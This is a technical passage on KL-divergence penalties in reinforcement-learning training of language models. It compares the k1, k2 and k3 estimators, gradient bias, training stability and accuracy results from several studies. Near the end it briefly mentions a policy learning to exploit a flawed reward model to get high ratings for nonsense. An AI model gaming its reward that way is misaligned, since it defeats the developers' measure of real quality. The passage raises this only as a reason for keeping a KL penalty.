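The baseline b is essential here because the score does not average to zero over outputs from an older policy, so changing b changes the average update. In on-policy training, a baseline only reduces noise. In the same example, both outputs have an adjusted reward of 0.620 at the optimum. Without a baseline, the average update at the optimum would be 0.620 × (0.5 − 0.731) = −0.143, and training would settle at p = 0.657 instead of 0.731. Adding a constant to both rewards would change where it settles again.

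Tang and colleagues estimate b for each output as the average adjusted reward of the other outputs for the same prompt, which adds no bias. This needs at least two outputs per prompt. With only one, a developer can instead train a separate estimate of b for each prompt alongside the policy.

They also suggest dropping the products of scores with earlier log-ratios, as is done in on-policy training. But those products average to zero only when the tokens come from the current policy, so dropping them off-policy introduces bias.

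In a small simulation with all outputs sampled from the reference policy, the squared penalty led to the correct optimum and the ordinary KL penalty did not. Tang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, again using only outputs from the reference policy, and the squared penalty gave higher accuracy than a per-token KL penalty. The two methods performed about equally well when about half of the outputs came from earlier in the same training run and the rest were fresh.

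## Does gradient bias matter in training?

Some of these biased gradients seriously harm training. Using k3 in the reward has made language models collapse, and using k1 in the loss often makes training unstable. The effect of using k3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, is harder to judge. It follows the gradient of the forward KL divergence instead of the reverse, yet training usually stays stable. Experimental results differ on how much harm this does, partly because the experiments measure different things.

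### Near the reference and far from it

Tang and Munos compared the gradients in three settings. In the smallest, with 100 possible outputs and a reward, k3 in the loss led to the forward KL optimum, as described earlier. When they removed the reward and trained the policy only to return to the reference, k3 in the loss also reduced the reverse KL divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient. Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the reference, so without a reward both gradients lead to the same policy.

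Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 problems from MATH, with a reward for matching the correct answer. They plotted the training reward against the divergence from the reference, so a better penalty would earn the same reward at a lower divergence. Using k1 in the loss gave the worst results at every β, as expected, since that term does not pull the policy toward the reference. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss produced similar curves. Tang and Munos suspect that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two KL divergences were nearly equal. They expected that longer training might separate the two methods, but did not test this.

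In the third setting, the policy started far from the reference. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model by minimizing the reverse KL divergence on its own outputs, a method called on-policy distillation. Putting k3 in the loss reduced the divergence only slightly, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. The full gradient, which includes each token's effect on later tokens, reduced it faster. Subtracting a leave-one-out baseline or dropping the products with earlier log-ratios sped this up further.

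This is good evidence that the bias matters when the two models are far apart. However, the results are measured by reverse KL divergence, and this favours the correct gradient because k3 in the loss does not minimize that divergence. A poor result therefore does not show that the smaller model learned less from the larger one. Developers who want to minimize the reverse KL in distillation can use k1 as a reward, as *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) does.

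### Four ways to apply the penalty

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH training problems, with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt, and every update used outputs from the current policy. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct asynchronously, with some processors generating text from an older version of the model while others updated it. These runs used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They set β to 0.005 and tested three delays.

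| KL term | On-policy, MATH | Asynchronous, Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stable | Unstable |
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Often unstable | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse | Unstable |

k3 in the reward failed on MATH at every β and with both models. Shah and colleagues suggest high bias and variance as the cause. The direction of the bias, away from the reference, is probably the main problem.

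With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of its run at 0.1. Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to the noise that the term adds. The term in effect subtracts β from every reward. Rewards here are 0 or 1, and after subtracting the leave-one-out baseline they lie between −1 and 1. At β = 1, the term therefore makes every positive value zero or negative, so the update doesn't make any sampled output more likely, even a correct one. The term's effect averages to zero in expectation, but not in any one batch. At β = 0.05 the shift is small, so it is odd that Llama was unstable there and stable at 0.1. Chance differences between runs may have contributed.

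When training is off-policy, k1 in the loss also pushes the policy away from the older version that generated the text. In line with this, Shah and colleagues found that splitting each batch of 1,024 outputs into several updates made training even less stable with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward, while k1 in the reward remained stable.

That left two stable methods to compare on accuracy. The tests included two sets of mathematics problems and, out of domain, MMLU questions on college physics, chemistry and biology. The table shows how much more accurate the models were with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss.

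| Model | Relative gain, mathematics | Relative gain, science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so 19.06% would raise an accuracy of 40% to 47.6%, not to 59%. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B asynchronously on MATH, the advantage also appeared on every test, even though none of the methods gives an unbiased gradient in that setting.

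Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct average gradient in on-policy training. k1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and k3 in both places did best on the science questions. All three methods with an unbiased gradient, including k1 in both places, beat k3 in the loss alone. The k3 comparison is especially informative because it keeps the estimator the same and adds only the missing part of its gradient. It also shows that k3 in the reward is harmful only on its own.

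### What could explain the accuracy gap

The results are consistent across two models and several tests, but they do not show that the direction of the KL divergence caused the gap. One reason is that k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward give penalties of different strengths at the same β. In the earlier two-output example, the gradient from k3 in the loss was about twice as large as the correct gradient. For long texts, k1 in the reward could give the stronger penalty, because it also penalizes each token for the divergence that follows it.

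Strength matters here because accuracy fell as β rose for both stable methods. Whichever method had the weaker penalty at a given β would therefore have had an advantage. Take the earlier problem that the reference solves 1% of the time. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy almost never fails under a reverse KL penalty but fails 4.9% of the time under a forward one. Lowering β to 0.005 cuts that failure rate to 0.5%. A comparison at equal β would count the difference at 0.05 as a defect of the forward penalty, although a smaller coefficient removes most of it. (Short training runs may not get near either optimum, and k3 in the loss matches the forward KL gradient only token by token.)

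Shah and colleagues found that, during training, the forward KL divergence stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and the entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. They say that neither measurement directly explains the accuracy gap. Both results are consistent with k3 in the loss holding the policy closer to the reference, but a forward KL penalty should lower the forward divergence anyway.

A fairer test would compare accuracy at the same divergence, which is close to what Tang and Munos did when they found similar curves. The two studies may therefore be compatible. If both methods follow the same curve but reach different points on it at a given β, their accuracy at that β will differ. The studies also measured different outcomes. Tang and Munos reported reward on the training problems, while Shah and colleagues tested on new ones.

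An older technique could make such comparisons easier. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how the first work on training language models from human preferences set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β to reach it:

e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β(1 + K e),

where K controls how fast β changes. If the measured divergence is 15 and the target is 10, e is limited to 0.2, and with K = 0.1 the coefficient rises by 2%. Two penalties trained toward the same target, with the same estimator measuring the divergence, would be much closer to equal in strength.

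The methods differ in the direction of the divergence, but k3 in the loss also ignores each token's effect on later tokens. Shah and colleagues did not test k2 in the loss for each token, which would separate the two biases because it corrects the direction but still ignores the effect on later tokens. Tang and Munos did separate them in the distillation test, where correcting the token-level gradient helped and adding the effect on later tokens helped further.

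Some of the reported gains could also be random variation. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that a single training run can differ by two or more percentage points from the average of repeated runs. Shah and colleagues averaged their final results over three seeds, but do not make clear whether they repeated the training or only the tests. A relative gain of 3.65% on an accuracy of 40% is 1.5 points, well within Verma's margin. The larger gains are harder to attribute to chance. Verma recommends k1 in the reward, based on the existing studies rather than new runs.

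### Larger gains with more than one cause

Zhang and colleagues report bigger improvements from their own method, Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG). They compared it with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The table shows the best accuracy on AIME mathematics competition problems that each method reached during training, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The REINFORCE version of RPG uses the loss with a constant coefficient.

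| Method | KL penalty | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | k3 in the loss | 44.0% | 40.6% |
| DAPO | None | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| RPG | Forward | 61.8% | 48.7% |
| RPG | Reverse | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| RPG, REINFORCE version | Forward | 59.6% | 50.3% |
| RPG, REINFORCE version | Reverse | 57.8% | 52.1% |

The headline gain of up to six points over DAPO comes from the final checkpoints on AIME 2025, where the REINFORCE version with a reverse KL penalty scored 50.7% and DAPO scored 44.7%. At their best checkpoints the gap was 4.7 points, and on AIME 2024 it was only 0.4. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so six points is slightly less than two problems.

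These gains can't all be attributed to the KL gradient, because RPG also clips importance weights differently and regularly replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty never ties the model to its starting point. The cleanest comparison in the table is between the forward and reverse versions of the same method, which both use an unbiased gradient before clipping. The forward version did better on AIME 2024 and the reverse version on AIME 2025. DAPO has no KL penalty but beat GRPO by a large margin, which suggests that other parts of a training method can matter more than the choice of estimator.

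Two studies compared the estimators on diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), k3 made training unstable. With k1, the KL estimate fell far below zero and the gradients kept growing, while training with k2 remained smooth. The method uses ratios for whole texts, which can be enormous, and this probably explains much of the instability with k3. But *MDPO* (2025) reports little difference between k2 and k3 in preliminary runs, and uses k2 because it is simpler to compute.

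### Training without a KL penalty

If a weaker penalty gives higher accuracy, developers may do better with none. Shah and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict a program's output from its input, or the reverse, without running the program. They used 15,000 generated problems, and set β = 0.1 in the runs with a penalty. The model trained without a KL term did best. Dropping the term also saves memory, because training no longer requires the reference model.

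The asynchronous runs are the main counterexample, since training on Countdown was unstable without a KL penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which GRPO without a KL term got worse during training when the reward was rare and came only at the end of an output. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 kept training stable over several updates per batch. These models started from scratch and had no fixed reference, so the penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the batch. This result therefore supports limiting how far the policy moves between batches, but not necessarily keeping it close to an original model.

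The benefit of a KL term seems to depend on how old the training data is and how long training lasts. With fresh outputs and a short run, the penalty has little instability to prevent and mainly limits the reward. In longer runs, a fixed reference can increasingly limit the policy as it improves. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, a method for long training runs that puts k2 in the loss and periodically resets the reference to a newer policy. They argue that the resets recover the lost performance while keeping the stability that the KL term provides.

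All of these accuracy tests use answers that a program can check. They are weak evidence about training on human preferences, where the reward comes from another model that the policy can learn to exploit. A KL penalty that lowers mathematics test scores might still keep the policy from producing nonsense that a flawed reward model rates highly.

### What developers use

The KL term was changed in at least one large training run because of its gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning method for a model whose post-training took more than 10% as much computation as its initial training. The method keeps GRPO and k3 but multiplies k3 by the importance weight, which restores the reverse KL gradient for each token. The paper reports that the unweighted version gives huge weights to tokens that have become much rarer under the policy than under the reference, and that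 the resulting noise accumulated, lowered sample quality and made training unstable.

If a token is 100 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, and the policy has not changed since it generated the token, the weight changes the gradient coefficient from −99 to −4.6. The weighted coefficient then moves toward zero as the token becomes rarer. DeepSeek's account fits the theory well, but the developers made several other changes to stabilize training and did not publish a comparison that isolates this one. They also varied the penalty's strength by subject and found that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none.

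*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (September 2026) still gives the original form, unweighted k3 in the loss, as the standard GRPO update. The RLHF Book's lecture describes a small fixed β as common practice among developers who keep the penalty. Open Instruct, a public training library, applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss, while Shah and colleagues note that another library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss. Their paper also lists the settings that select k1 in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, so users of these libraries can switch to it without writing new code.
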